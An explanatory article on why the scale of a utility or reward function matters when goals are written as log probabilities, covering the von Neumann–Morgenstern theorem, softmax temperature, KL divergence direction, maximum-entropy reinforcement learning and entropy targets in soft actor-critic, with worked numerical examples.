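# Temperature, precision and entropy bonuses when goals are written as log probabilities

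## Why does the size of a utility function usually not matter, and what makes it matter?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice under risk, where the agent can't pick an outcome directly and instead picks among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). In the standard theory, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum over outcomes of utility times probability. The unit of utility is arbitrary, because doubling every number leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

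Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience sometimes write goals as a probability distribution in which preferred outcomes are more probable. The logarithm of an outcome's probability then serves as its utility, and the agent plans with the same mathematics statisticians use to infer hidden causes from data. Doubling these utilities can change behaviour, because it changes how much reward the agent gives up for randomness, information or a chance at a better outcome. In machine learning, a temperature controls the size of the utilities. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, uses a precision instead, which works like an inverse temperature.

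### Utility has no natural scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the classical result in 1944. They asked when an agent's preferences among lotteries can be represented by the expected value of a utility function. The lecture notes *Decision Making under Risk*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, prove the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. Such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy the independence axiom (mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change their order). By the same theorem, the function is unique "up to positive affine transformation", which means that u and ũ represent the same preferences if and only if ũ = au + b for some positive a and any b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature scales, where multiplying by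 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves the agent's ranking of lotteries unchanged. This is because probabilities sum to 1, so the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) also shows the converse, that any two utility functions for the same agent are related in this way. The proof takes an outcome x that the agent prefers to y, and a third outcome z that ranks between them. At some probability λ, the agent is indifferent between getting z for certain and a gamble that yields x with probability λ and y otherwise. Any utility function for this agent must therefore put z at the fraction λ of the way from y to x. Once the utilities of x and y are chosen, every other utility is fixed, and those two choices correspond to choosing a and b.

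Preferences do fix the ratio between intervals of utility. The LessWrong entry *utility function* describes an agent for whom the step from vanilla ice cream to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. This agent is indifferent between vanilla for certain and a 62.5% chance of chocolate with nothing otherwise, because 1/1.6 = 0.625. Multiplying the utilities by 2 or adding 5 to them leaves the figure at 62.5%, but a non-linear change alters it. If no ice cream has a utility of zero, taking the square root of each utility raises the figure to about 79%.

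### From utilities to probabilities

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into probabilities. It exponentiates each number and divides by the total. Applied to a utility function U over possible worlds w, it gives

P(w) = exp(U(w)/α) / Z

where α is a positive number, the temperature, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all worlds. Physicists call P a Boltzmann distribution.

Adding a constant c to every utility multiplies every exponential by exp(c/α). Z grows by the same factor, the two cancel, and P stays the same. Multiplication does not cancel. The odds between two worlds are

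P(w)/P(w′) = exp((U(w) − U(w′))/α)

so doubling U squares the odds. At α = 1, two worlds that differ by one unit of utility get probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Double the utilities and the split is 88% to 12%. Multiply them by ten and the better world is 22,026 times as probable as the worse one. Halving α has exactly the same effect as doubling U, since only the ratio U/α enters the formula.

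The distribution P therefore specifies the scale of the utility function, which preferences satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not determine. Whether that scale affects behaviour depends on how the agent uses P.

### Pursuing a distribution and matching it

Write Q for the distribution over worlds that an action would produce. An agent could choose the action with the highest expected log probability, meaning the average of ln P(w) when w comes from Q. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

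E_Q[ln P] = E_Q[U]/α − ln Z

Because ln Z is the same for every action and 1/α is positive, the right-hand side is a positive affine transformation of expected utility. The agent therefore ranks actions exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would at any temperature, so the scale of the utility function still doesn't matter. johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, restated the equivalence in terms of coding. The length of the description of w in a code optimised for P is −ln P(w), and the agent picks the action whose results have the shortest expected description.

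Alternatively the agent could try to make Q resemble P. The usual measure of resemblance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of ln Q − ln P. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and swapping Q and P generally changes its value. Expanding it brings in entropy, written H(Q), which is the average of minus the log probability of what happens. Entropy is zero for a certain outcome and ln n for a uniform choice among n options. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss carries ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The expansion is

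KL(Q‖P) = −H(Q) − E_Q[ln P]

Substitute the formula for E_Q[ln P] and multiply through by −α, and minimising the divergence turns out to be the same as maximising

E_Q[U] + αH(Q)

The matching agent maximizes utility plus entropy, with each nat of entropy counting as much as α units of utility. Entropy is measured in nats whatever the units of U, so multiplying U by ten with α fixed makes entropy count for a tenth as much relative to utility. The scale of U therefore matters because of the added entropy term.

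Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the first procedure an evidence objective and the second a divergence objective. (Their formula for turning reward into a desired distribution has a minus sign in the exponent, which must be a slip, since their text makes the most rewarding observation the most desired.) They compared the two numerically, using a desired distribution with two humps, centred at 1 and 4. The fitted distribution collapsed to a very sharp spike at the higher hump under the evidence objective, but matched the target almost exactly under the divergence objective. They note that the two objectives become identical when the desired distribution is highly peaked, which is the limit of very large utilities.

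### Two actions and two worlds

Suppose there is a good world and a bad one. Action A produces the good world with probability 0.99, and action B produces it with probability 0.5. Let α be 1, the utility of the bad world be 0, and the utility of the good world be g. An expected-utility maximiser chooses A for any positive g.

A's outcome is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.056 nats, while B is a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The table shows both objectives for a tiny gap and a larger one.

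| Utility gap g | Action | Expected log P | Entropy of Q | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | A | −0.6927 | 0.0560 | 0.6367 |
| 0.001 | B | −0.6931 | 0.6931 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | A | −0.1469 | 0.0560 | 0.0909 |
| 2 | B | −1.1269 | 0.6931 | 0.4338 |

Expected log probability is higher for A at both gaps. The matching agent, which minimizes divergence, takes B when the gap is 0.001. At that gap, P is almost a fair coin, so B matches it nearly perfectly. By choosing B, the agent lowers the probability of the good world by 49 percentage points, which reduces expected utility by 0.00049, and gains 0.637 nats of entropy.

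The order flips where 0.49g equals 0.637, at a gap of about 1.30 nats. At other temperatures, the agent chooses A when g/α exceeds 1.30, so with a utility gap of 1 it chooses A only when the temperature is below about 0.77. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has no such threshold, because gaps of 0.001 and 2 between the only two outcomes represent the same preference.

### The exchange on LessWrong

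The example comes from a comment thread. On 5 March 2018, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, about Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated active inference. Alexander had also asked on Tumblr how a probability distribution could equal a utility function, and which distribution, for example, corresponds to "maximize paperclips".

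Paul Christiano answered in a comment that U corresponds to P(w) ∝ exp(U(w)), and that maximising expected log probability under P is the same as maximising expected utility. Each additional paperclip might make a world 10% more probable, or twice as probable for an agent that really wants paperclips. Those two agents value a paperclip at 0.095 and 0.693 nats. They have the same preferences by the affine theorem, but Christiano held that the difference determines how an agent trades paperclips against other kinds of surprise.

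The commenter vV_Vv objected that utility is defined only up to a positive affine transformation, while the softmax is invariant only to shifts. As an example, vV_Vv gave the two actions above, with a gap of 0.001, and calculated scores of −2.31 nats for action A and −0.69 for action B, which made B the preferred action. Christiano replied, "To get behavior you need preferences + temperature", and agreed that his formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy.

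He conceded a little more than he had to, because his sentence about expected log probability was correct if the average runs over Q, the agent's forecast, as the table shows. vV_Vv had averaged ln Q over P instead, and said so, noting that A wins if the roles are reversed. The objection about scale still stands, because an agent that minimises KL(Q‖P) also chooses B.

Christiano proposed fixing this by applying the exponential to whole sequences of actions, making the probability of a sequence proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. In the example, the agent would then choose A with probability 50.01% at a gap of 0.001, 65% at a gap of 1.30 and 99% at a gap of 10. A is more probable at every positive gap, and the scale of the utility function sets how reliably the agent chooses it. The remaining randomness is in the agent's own choices, and the agent gets no credit for a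 coin toss out in the world.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

vV_Vv's numbers belong to KL(P‖Q), which machine-learning researchers usually call the forward direction when P is the target. KL(Q‖P) is the reverse. In the reverse direction the average runs over what the agent expects to happen, so expected utility appears as a separate term with entropy beside it. In the forward direction the average runs over P, which the agent's action does not affect, and utility enters only through the weights on different worlds.

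The two directions of the KL divergence can disagree about the same actions. The preference between A and B switches at a gap of about 1.75 nats under the forward divergence, KL(P‖Q), and 1.30 under the reverse. The disagreement is much larger for an action C that produces the good world for certain. C gives the bad world zero probability and P gives it some, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite for C at any finite gap, and an agent using the forward divergence would never choose C. An agent using the reverse divergence prefers C to A once the gap exceeds about 5.6 nats.

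*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes the forward direction as mode-covering and the reverse as more mode-seeking. In its tests on a small model learning mathematical reasoning, the reverse direction worked better. The suggested reason is that the forward direction kept entropy too high, but this is a conjecture from one model on one kind of task.

vV_Vv thought that averaging over Q "does not correspond to how inference is normally done". This is true of maximum-likelihood estimation, in which a statistician fits a model Q to data from P and so minimises the forward divergence. Variational inference, the approximate method behind most of the work on planning, uses the reverse. Reward maximisation leads there too. Developers of language models often maximise expected reward minus a penalty of τ times the divergence from a reference policy, and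 *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes out why this amounts to matching: the shortfall from the best achievable score equals τ times the reverse divergence from a target distribution, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over τ. When the reference is uniform, the penalty is an entropy bonus up to a constant, as follows from an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025).

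### Why match at all?

Someone with an ordinary utility function may find it odd to want matching. Another commenter under Scott Alexander's post, Bird Concept, argued that a person who values apples at 3 units and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not a 75–25 split. Eli Sennesh, then a doctoral student working on probabilistic models of the mind, replied that a person who wants only apples should not be willing to pay for an orange. But paying one unit for an orange shows only that an orange is better than nothing, and Bird Concept was asking about the choice between an orange and an apple. Sennesh had elsewhere described a probabilistic goal as a statement of how often one wants to see each outcome, and Daniel Kokotajlo answered that utility functions do not have that form. Kokotajlo was right, because a target frequency is a further commitment that, by the affine theorem, the preferences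 do not determine. Even the 75–25 split depends on a choice of scale, since the softmax of 3 and 1 at α = 1 is 88–12.

In experiments where one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option on about a tenth of the trials, which psychologists call probability matching. Millidge and colleagues argue that minimising a divergence produces this behaviour, so it need not be mere irrationality. The argument works if the desired distribution has the proportions 90 to 10, which requires a gap of ln 9, or 2.20 nats, between the log probabilities. If the utilities are the reward rates themselves, 0.9 and 0.1, the split at α = 1 is 69–31, so the explanation needs a temperature chosen to fit the data. Millidge and colleagues accept that matching earns less on simple, unchanging tasks, but suggest that the extra exploration may be worthwhile in changing environments.

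### Two fields that write goals this way

Control as inference comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent usually maximises the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to each step a yes-or-no variable for whether behaviour is optimal, and sets the log probability of "yes" equal to the reward (in general, the reward divided by the temperature). Conditioning on "yes" at every step yields a policy that, in a deterministic environment, maximises expected reward plus an entropy term. Levine notes that larger rewards reduce the relative weight of the entropy term, and that the problem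 becomes ordinary reinforcement learning in the limit of infinitely large rewards.

In active inference, an agent's preferences are a probability distribution over the observations it expects or wants to make, which a modeller can build by putting rewards through a softmax. The agent compares policies, often sequences of actions, by their expected free energy, which combines the expected log preference with the information the agent expects to gain. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) identifies this information gain as the main difference from control as inference, whose objective has no term for seeking information. Information gain is also measured in nats, so the sharpness of the preference distribution determines how much reward the agent will give up for information. Doubling the log preferences halves the reward it will give up for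 the same information.

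## How does temperature put a price on randomness in reinforcement learning?

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL), an agent maximises its expected reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, summed over time, so a nat of entropy is again worth α units of reward. A designer could add the entropy term by hand, but it also follows from the optimality variables in Levine's model, and that derivation shows where the temperature comes in.

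### From optimality to entropy

In a task with T steps, the agent is in state s_t at step t, takes action a_t and receives the reward r(s_t, a_t). The dynamics are deterministic, so the state and action fix the next state. Every state has the same number of available actions. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions.

The variable O_t equals 1 if step t is optimal, with probability

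p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)/α)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards in this formula must be zero or negative. Levine points out that subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this. With a fixed number of steps, the subtraction lowers every trajectory's total by the same amount and has no other effect.

Suppose the agent initially picks actions uniformly at random, so that all feasible trajectories from the starting state are equally probable. The probability that every step of a trajectory is optimal is a product of exponentials, which equals the exponential of the summed rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

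p(trajectory | every step optimal) = exp(R/α) / Z

where R is the total reward along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R/α) over all feasible trajectories. This is the softmax again, with trajectories in place of worlds. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) describes it as a Boltzmann distribution over trajectories, which gives physical ideas such as temperature and free energy direct counterparts in MaxEnt RL.

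A policy π also produces a distribution over trajectories. Under deterministic dynamics, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the action probabilities π(a_t|s_t) along it. The KL divergence from the policy's distribution to the conditioned one is therefore

KL = E_π[Σ_t ln π(a_t|s_t) − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)/α] + ln Z

The average of −ln π(a_t|s_t) is the policy's entropy at s_t. Multiplying by −α and dropping the term in ln Z, which no policy can change, leaves

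J(π) = E_π[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) + αH(π(·|s_t)))]

A policy that minimises the divergence maximises J. With deterministic dynamics, the divergence can be zero, in which case J equals α ln Z. When chance affects the next state, conditioning on optimality would also change the probabilities of chance events. Levine recovers the same objective by holding those probabilities fixed.

The derivation explains the form of the entropy bonus, but it gives no independent reason to want randomness. Levine admits that the exponential may at first seem a "peculiar and arbitrary choice". *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the derivation with α included and calls maximum entropy a "postulate". Sanov's theorem, from statistics, does not apply here, because it identifies the maximum-entropy distribution as the most likely one given some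 measured averages, and a reward function is not a measured average. The inference also does not supply a value for α.

Levine credits earlier researchers with connecting control and inference. Bert Kappen (2005) and Emanuel Todorov (2006) found classes of control problems that become linear when one exponentiates the value function. Brian Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy in 2008 to infer rewards from observed behaviour, and Ziebart developed the general framework in a 2010 thesis. Ziebart's version weights each state and action directly by the exponential of its reward, without optimality variables, and leads to the same policy.

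### Soft values

Long tasks have far too many trajectories to list, so algorithms work one state at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) the most reward plus entropy that the agent can expect from s onwards. In state s, the agent chooses π to maximise

Σ_a π(a|s)Q(s, a) + αH(π(·|s))

Let p be the softmax of Q/α. Each Q(s, a) equals α ln p(a) plus the constant α ln Σ exp(Q/α), and substituting this into the sum turns it into

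α ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α) − α KL(π‖p)

The divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals p. The remaining term is the soft value, and the full solution is

V(s) = α ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

The third line is the soft Bellman equation, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Levine interprets discounting as a 1 − γ probability, at each step, of moving to a state with no further reward, so the derivation above already covers it. V includes the entropy of the current choice, but Q does not because the action is already given.

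With n actions, the soft value V lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus α ln n. As α approaches zero, V approaches the largest Q. If several actions tie for best, the policy approaches a uniform choice among them in this limit, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. As α grows without limit, the policy approaches a uniform choice among all n actions.

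### A choice between rewards of 1 and 0

Suppose the agent chooses once between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. The expected reward then equals the probability of choosing the better action.

| Temperature α | Probability of the better action | Entropy bonus αH | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.00000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 6.919 | 7.444 |

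At α = 1, the soft value of 1.313 consists of 0.731 in reward and 0.582 in entropy bonus. An agent that always took the better action would score 1. By taking the worse one 26.9% of the time, the agent loses 0.269 in reward and gains 0.582 in entropy bonus, which leaves it 0.313 ahead. At α = 10, almost all of the soft value is entropy bonus, and the agent behaves nearly as if the two rewards were equal.

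The temperature α is the marginal rate at which the agent gives up expected reward for entropy. Let p be the probability of the better action. Raising p by a small amount dp adds dp to the expected reward and lowers the entropy by ln(p/(1 − p)) dp. At the optimum, the log odds ln(p/(1 − p)) equal 1/α, so the marginal rate is exactly α units of reward per nat. The average rate is lower, because the first departures from certainty give up less reward per nat. At α = 1, the agent gives up 0.269 units of reward for 0.582 nats, or about 0.46 per nat.

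### Scaling reward and temperature

Multiplying every reward and the temperature by c leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the objective J becomes c times as large for every policy. The soft values Q and V are also multiplied by c, which cancels in (Q − V)/α. Rewards of 10 and 0 at α = 10 therefore give the better action a probability of 0.731, just as rewards of 1 and 0 do at α = 1.

Multiplying only the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c, as it did for the softmax of utilities. With rewards of 10 and 0 and α = 1, the agent chooses the better action 99.995% of the time, as in the first row of the table.

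Blumenthal and colleagues point out that α has the same units as the reward for one step. If an engineer converts rewards from dollars to cents, the temperature has to rise from, say, 2 dollars per nat to 200 cents per nat. MaxEnt RL therefore still allows any unit of utility, as long as the temperature changes with the unit. Without knowing the scale of the rewards, a reader can tell little from the temperature about how random the agent will be.

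This equivalence lets researchers leave the temperature out of their equations. *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2018) defines the objective with α, then omits α because it "can always be subsumed into the reward". *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same fact in its proof. In the paper's toy task, the entropy bonus leads the agent to the wrong state at α = 1. Multiplying the task's rewards by α reproduces the mistake at any other temperature, because it scales all the soft values by the same factor and so preserves their order.

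Omitting α from the equations doesn't remove the need to choose it. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced a widely used MaxEnt algorithm and tested it on simulated robots. They left the temperature at 1 and multiplied the rewards by a number tuned for each robot. The multiplier was 5 for four of the robots, and 20 and 10 for two versions of a humanoid, which is equivalent to using the original rewards with temperatures of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1.

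The ant performed worse when the multiplier was too small or too large. With small rewards, its policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution. Larger rewards bring the MaxEnt objective closer to reward alone, so a perfect optimiser would have earned more, and the objective can't explain this second failure. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute it to a lack of exploration. Later versions of the algorithm adjust α automatically during training.

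### How much reward the agent can lose

A short argument limits the reward that an optimal MaxEnt agent gives up. Write R(π) for a policy's expected discounted reward and S(π) for its expected discounted entropy. Let π* be a policy that maximises reward alone and π_α a policy that maximises R + αS. By the definition of π_α,

R(π*) + αS(π*) ≤ R(π_α) + αS(π_α)

With |A| actions, the entropy at each step lies between zero and ln|A|. The discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Rearranging the inequality gives

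R(π*) − R(π_α) ≤ α(S(π_α) − S(π*)) ≤ α ln|A|/(1 − γ)

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) generalizes the argument to a penalty for diverging from a reference policy. A uniform reference policy gives the bound above.

With four actions and α = 0.01, the limit on lost reward is 0.139 at γ = 0.9, 1.39 at γ = 0.99 and 13.9 at γ = 0.999. The limit grows with the discount factor γ because the agent can collect the entropy bonus at every step, and a higher γ gives later bonuses more weight.

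How much this growth matters depends on how the task gives rewards. If every step gives a reward between 0 and 1, the largest possible total reward grows at the same rate as the bonus, and the agent loses at most 1.4% of that total in this example. If the task instead gives a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal and then ends, an agent that wanders at random forever collects an entropy bonus worth 1.39 at γ = 0.99, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. At γ = 0.9, the bonus is only 0.139. Shorter steps also favour entropy, since an agent that makes twice as many decisions per second can collect up to twice as much bonus per second while the reward per second stays the same.

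The bound is often far above the actual loss. In the choice between rewards of 1 and 0, the agent loses 1/(1 + exp(1/α)). This is 0.269 at α = 1, where the bound is 0.693, and 0.000045 at α = 0.1, where the bound is 0.069. Müller and Cayci prove that for finite sets of states and actions the loss falls exponentially in 1/α, at a rate that depends on the problem. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to a polynomial factor, so the exponential rate can't be improved. In the one-step example, the rate is the gap of 1 between the two rewards. An agent with a small temperature therefore loses almost no reward when the best action is clearly better than the rest.

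### Entropy in future values and in the current choice

Researchers use "entropy bonus" for two different methods, and soft actor-critic uses both. Its critic estimates Q, and its actor adjusts the policy to raise Q plus α times the entropy at the current state. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) defines the critic's value to include rewards from the current step onward but entropy only from the next step onward, because the current step's entropy enters when the actor improves the policy.

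When the critic counts entropy in the value of future states, it is an entropy reward, which gives the agent a reason to seek states where it can act randomly. If only the actor uses entropy, the method is one-step entropy regularisation, which makes the current choice more random but adds nothing to the value of later states. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this an "entropy cost" and list A3C, A2C and MPO as well-known algorithms that use it without an entropy reward.

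The two methods lead to different behaviour in a two-step task. The agent first turns left or right and then chooses between two actions. On the left, one action gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives −10. On the right, both give 0. α is 1, and there is no discounting.

With an entropy reward, the soft value is 0.500 on the left, where the agent has to be careful, and ln 2 = 0.693 on the right, where it can choose freely, so the agent turns right with probability 0.548. Weighting each trajectory by the exponential of its reward gives the same probability. The trajectory with a reward of 0.5 has a weight of exp(0.5) = 1.649, the two on the right have a weight of 1 each, and the one with a reward of −10 has a weight of almost zero. The trajectory with a reward of 0.5 is the most probable single trajectory, at 45%, but the two on the right are more probable together.

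With one-step regularisation, turning right is worth 0 and turning left just under 0.5, so the agent turns right with probability 0.378. This probability comes only from randomness in the first choice, since the freedom that follows adds nothing to the value of turning right. The entropy reward also stops favouring the right when the temperature α falls below 0.5/ln 2, or about 0.72.

Yu and colleagues warn against treating one-step regularisation as a bonus for the entropy of the next state alone. Such a bonus would still favour turning right, since the next state depends on the action. One-step regularisation applies to the whole policy at the current state and doesn't favour any particular action.

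Experiments suggest that training often needs only the regularisation. Yu and colleagues removed the entropy reward from soft actor-critic, kept entropy in the actor's update, and found comparable or better performance across a large set of continuous-control tasks. They also review two smaller comparisons. On six Atari games, John Schulman and colleagues found results with the entropy reward to be "the same or possibly better than" those without it. Nino Vieillard and colleagues saw no significant benefit on the Atari game Asterix, and saw one on a pole-balancing task only with certain settings. These experiments tested how well agents learn to earn reward, not whether a designer might want the behaviour that an entropy reward produces.

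### Sampling temperature

"Temperature" also refers to a setting that a user can change after training. A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the usual procedure of dividing the logits by a sampling temperature before applying the softmax. Raising this temperature makes the output more random without changing the logits.

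In a one-step choice, sampling temperature and the MaxEnt temperature are interchangeable. A policy trained at α and sampled at temperature T has the same action probabilities as one trained at αT and sampled at temperature 1. The equivalence fails over several steps, because the MaxEnt temperature also changes the values of future states.

Suppose a designer trains the agent in the two-step task with an entropy reward at α = 1, then lowers the sampling temperature to 0.5 to make the agent less random. This squares the odds between actions, so the probability of turning right rises from 0.548 to 0.595. Training at α = 0.5 would instead have reduced that probability to 0.424, because free choice on the right would have been worth only 0.347. If the designer removes all randomness from the agent trained at α = 1, it always turns right and earns nothing, whereas the original random policy earned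 0.226 on average.

Removing randomness after training often works better than keeping it. When Haarnoja and colleagues tested soft actor-critic on the ant task, using the mean of its action distribution instead of a random draw generally raised the return. They caution that the mean action does not, in general, maximise reward.

Sampling temperature can also influence training indirectly. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) draws training examples from a language model at a modified temperature but updates the unmodified policy. This mismatch biases the updates, and the method uses the bias to control the policy's entropy. The objective contains no entropy term, so it assigns no reward value to a nat of entropy.

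## Is the scale of reward arbitrary again if the amount of randomness is fixed?

Instead of setting the temperature α, a designer can set a target entropy H̄, which is how random the agent must be on average, and let α take whatever value produces that much entropy. Multiplying every reward by ten then multiplies α by ten and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Requiring an average entropy

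The second paper on soft actor-critic, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), removes the entropy bonus from the goal and makes entropy a constraint. The agent maximises expected reward subject to

E_π[−ln π(a_t|s_t)] ≥ H̄ at every step t

The average is over the states the agent might be in at step t, so the agent can be nearly deterministic in one state and very random in another. The paper argues that forcing the same entropy in every state would be a poor solution, because an agent should explore where the best action is uncertain and commit where it is clear.

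A Lagrange multiplier converts the constraint into a price. For a single step, the Lagrangian is

L(π, α) = E_π[r] + α(H(π) − H̄), with α ≥ 0

At any given α, the term αH̄ is a constant, so the policy π_α that maximises L is the MaxEnt policy at temperature α. The correct α is the one that minimises L(π_α, α). A small change in α also changes π_α, but this has no first-order effect on L because π_α already maximises it. The derivative is therefore H(π_α) − H̄, and gradient descent with step size λ gives

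α ← α − λ(H(π_α) − H̄)

α falls when the policy is more random than the target requires and rises when it is less random. For longer tasks, the paper works backwards from the last step with a separate α for each step, then drops the dependence on time to get a practical algorithm. That algorithm estimates the entropy from sampled actions and makes one small update to α after each update of the critic and actor. The convergence guarantee holds only under convexity assumptions that neural networks violate, but the method worked well on all the simulated robots in the paper.

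The usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a simulated cheetah with six joints. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous, so the formula uses probability densities, which can exceed 1. Soft actor-critic keeps each action between −1 and 1. A uniform distribution with an entropy of −1 nat has a width of 0.37, about 18% of that range.

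### Why the reward scale drops out

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number c. The constraint doesn't mention reward, so exactly the same policies satisfy it. Each of them earns c times as much as before, so the best one is still the best. The new Lagrangian is

cE_π[r] + α′(H(π) − H̄) = c(E_π[r] + (α′/c)(H(π) − H̄))

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c gives c times the old Lagrangian, with α′/c in place of α, so the new temperature is α′ = cα and the optimal policy stays the same. In a task with a fixed number of steps, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy either. The constrained problem therefore leaves the unit and zero of reward arbitrary, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does for utility.

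The single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 shows how the target now determines the policy.

| Target entropy (nats) | Probability of the better action | α for rewards 1 and 0 | α for rewards 10 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.911 | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.646 | 1.66 | 16.6 |

At a target entropy of 0.5 nats, the agent takes the worse action a fifth of the time, whether that action's reward is lower by 1 or by 10. Unlike an agent with a fixed temperature, it does not respond to the overall scale of reward, so the designer can only make it more cautious by changing the target.

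The relative sizes of reward gaps in different states still matter, because the same α applies to all states. Suppose the agent faces two choices equally often, one with rewards of 1 and 0 and the other with rewards of 10 and 0, and the target is an average entropy of 0.5 nats. Meeting the target requires an α of about 4.43. The agent then takes the better action 55.6% of the time when the gap is 1 and 90.5% of the time when it is 10, so it acts more randomly where mistakes lose less reward. Multiplying all four rewards by the same positive constant preserves both percentages.

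When actions are continuous, the entropy target also depends on the units used for the actions. If an engineer rescales the actions to run from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, the same behaviour has 2.30 more nats of entropy per dimension. A uniform distribution that meets a target of −1 nat per dimension then covers only 1.8% of the range. The designer has to supply the target, which the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as a hyper-parameter. The version of soft actor-critic in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training to make the policy less random.

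### Before the temperature has settled

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a paper on controlling underwater vehicles, states that the reward scale needs no tuning when α is adjusted automatically. The proof supports this for the final policy, but training starts from some fixed α, and each update changes α by an amount that depends only on entropy.

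Suppose the target entropy is 0.5 nats, α starts at 1 and the step size is 0.01. With rewards of 1 and 0, the entropy starts at 0.582 nats and α falls to 0.72. With rewards of 10 and 0, the entropy starts at 0.0005 nats and α must rise to 7.2. The entropy is never more than 0.5 nats below the target, so α rises by at most 0.005 per update and takes at least 1,240 updates to reach 7.2, even if the policy adjusts perfectly after each one. The agent is nearly deterministic for much of this time. This does no harm if it has already learned which action is better, but an agent that is still learning may stop trying the alternatives.

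To reproduce the original course of training, the designer would also have to multiply the starting α and its step size by ten, and adjust the critic's learning to the larger values. Limits on α also break the invariance. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses soft actor-critic to steer a simulated underwater robot along a pipeline, with a target entropy of −1.8 and a minimum α of 0.018. If smaller rewards required an α of 0.005, this minimum would keep the policy's entropy above the target.

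### Normalised returns and trajectory budgets

DreamerV3, an algorithm by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined trajectories, uses an entropy coefficient of 0.0003 on every task and rescales returns, the discounted sums of future rewards. It divides them by a running estimate of the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles. Multiplying the rewards by c also multiplies the gap by c, so the normalised returns stay the same. In the original units, the temperature is 0.0003 times the gap. DreamerV3 never divides by less than 1, so small returns keep their scale, which avoids magnifying noise when rewards are rare. Unlike an entropy target, this method lets entropy fall as the agent finds clear differences between actions.

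*Mind Your Entropy* keeps the constraint but applies it to the discounted entropy of a whole trajectory. It uses one critic for reward and another for entropy, neither of which includes α. In ordinary soft actor-critic, the critic's values include an entropy reward weighted by α, so they go out of date whenever α changes. With separate critics, multiplying the rewards by c affects only the reward critic, and the invariance proof still holds with the trajectory's entropy in place of the single step's.

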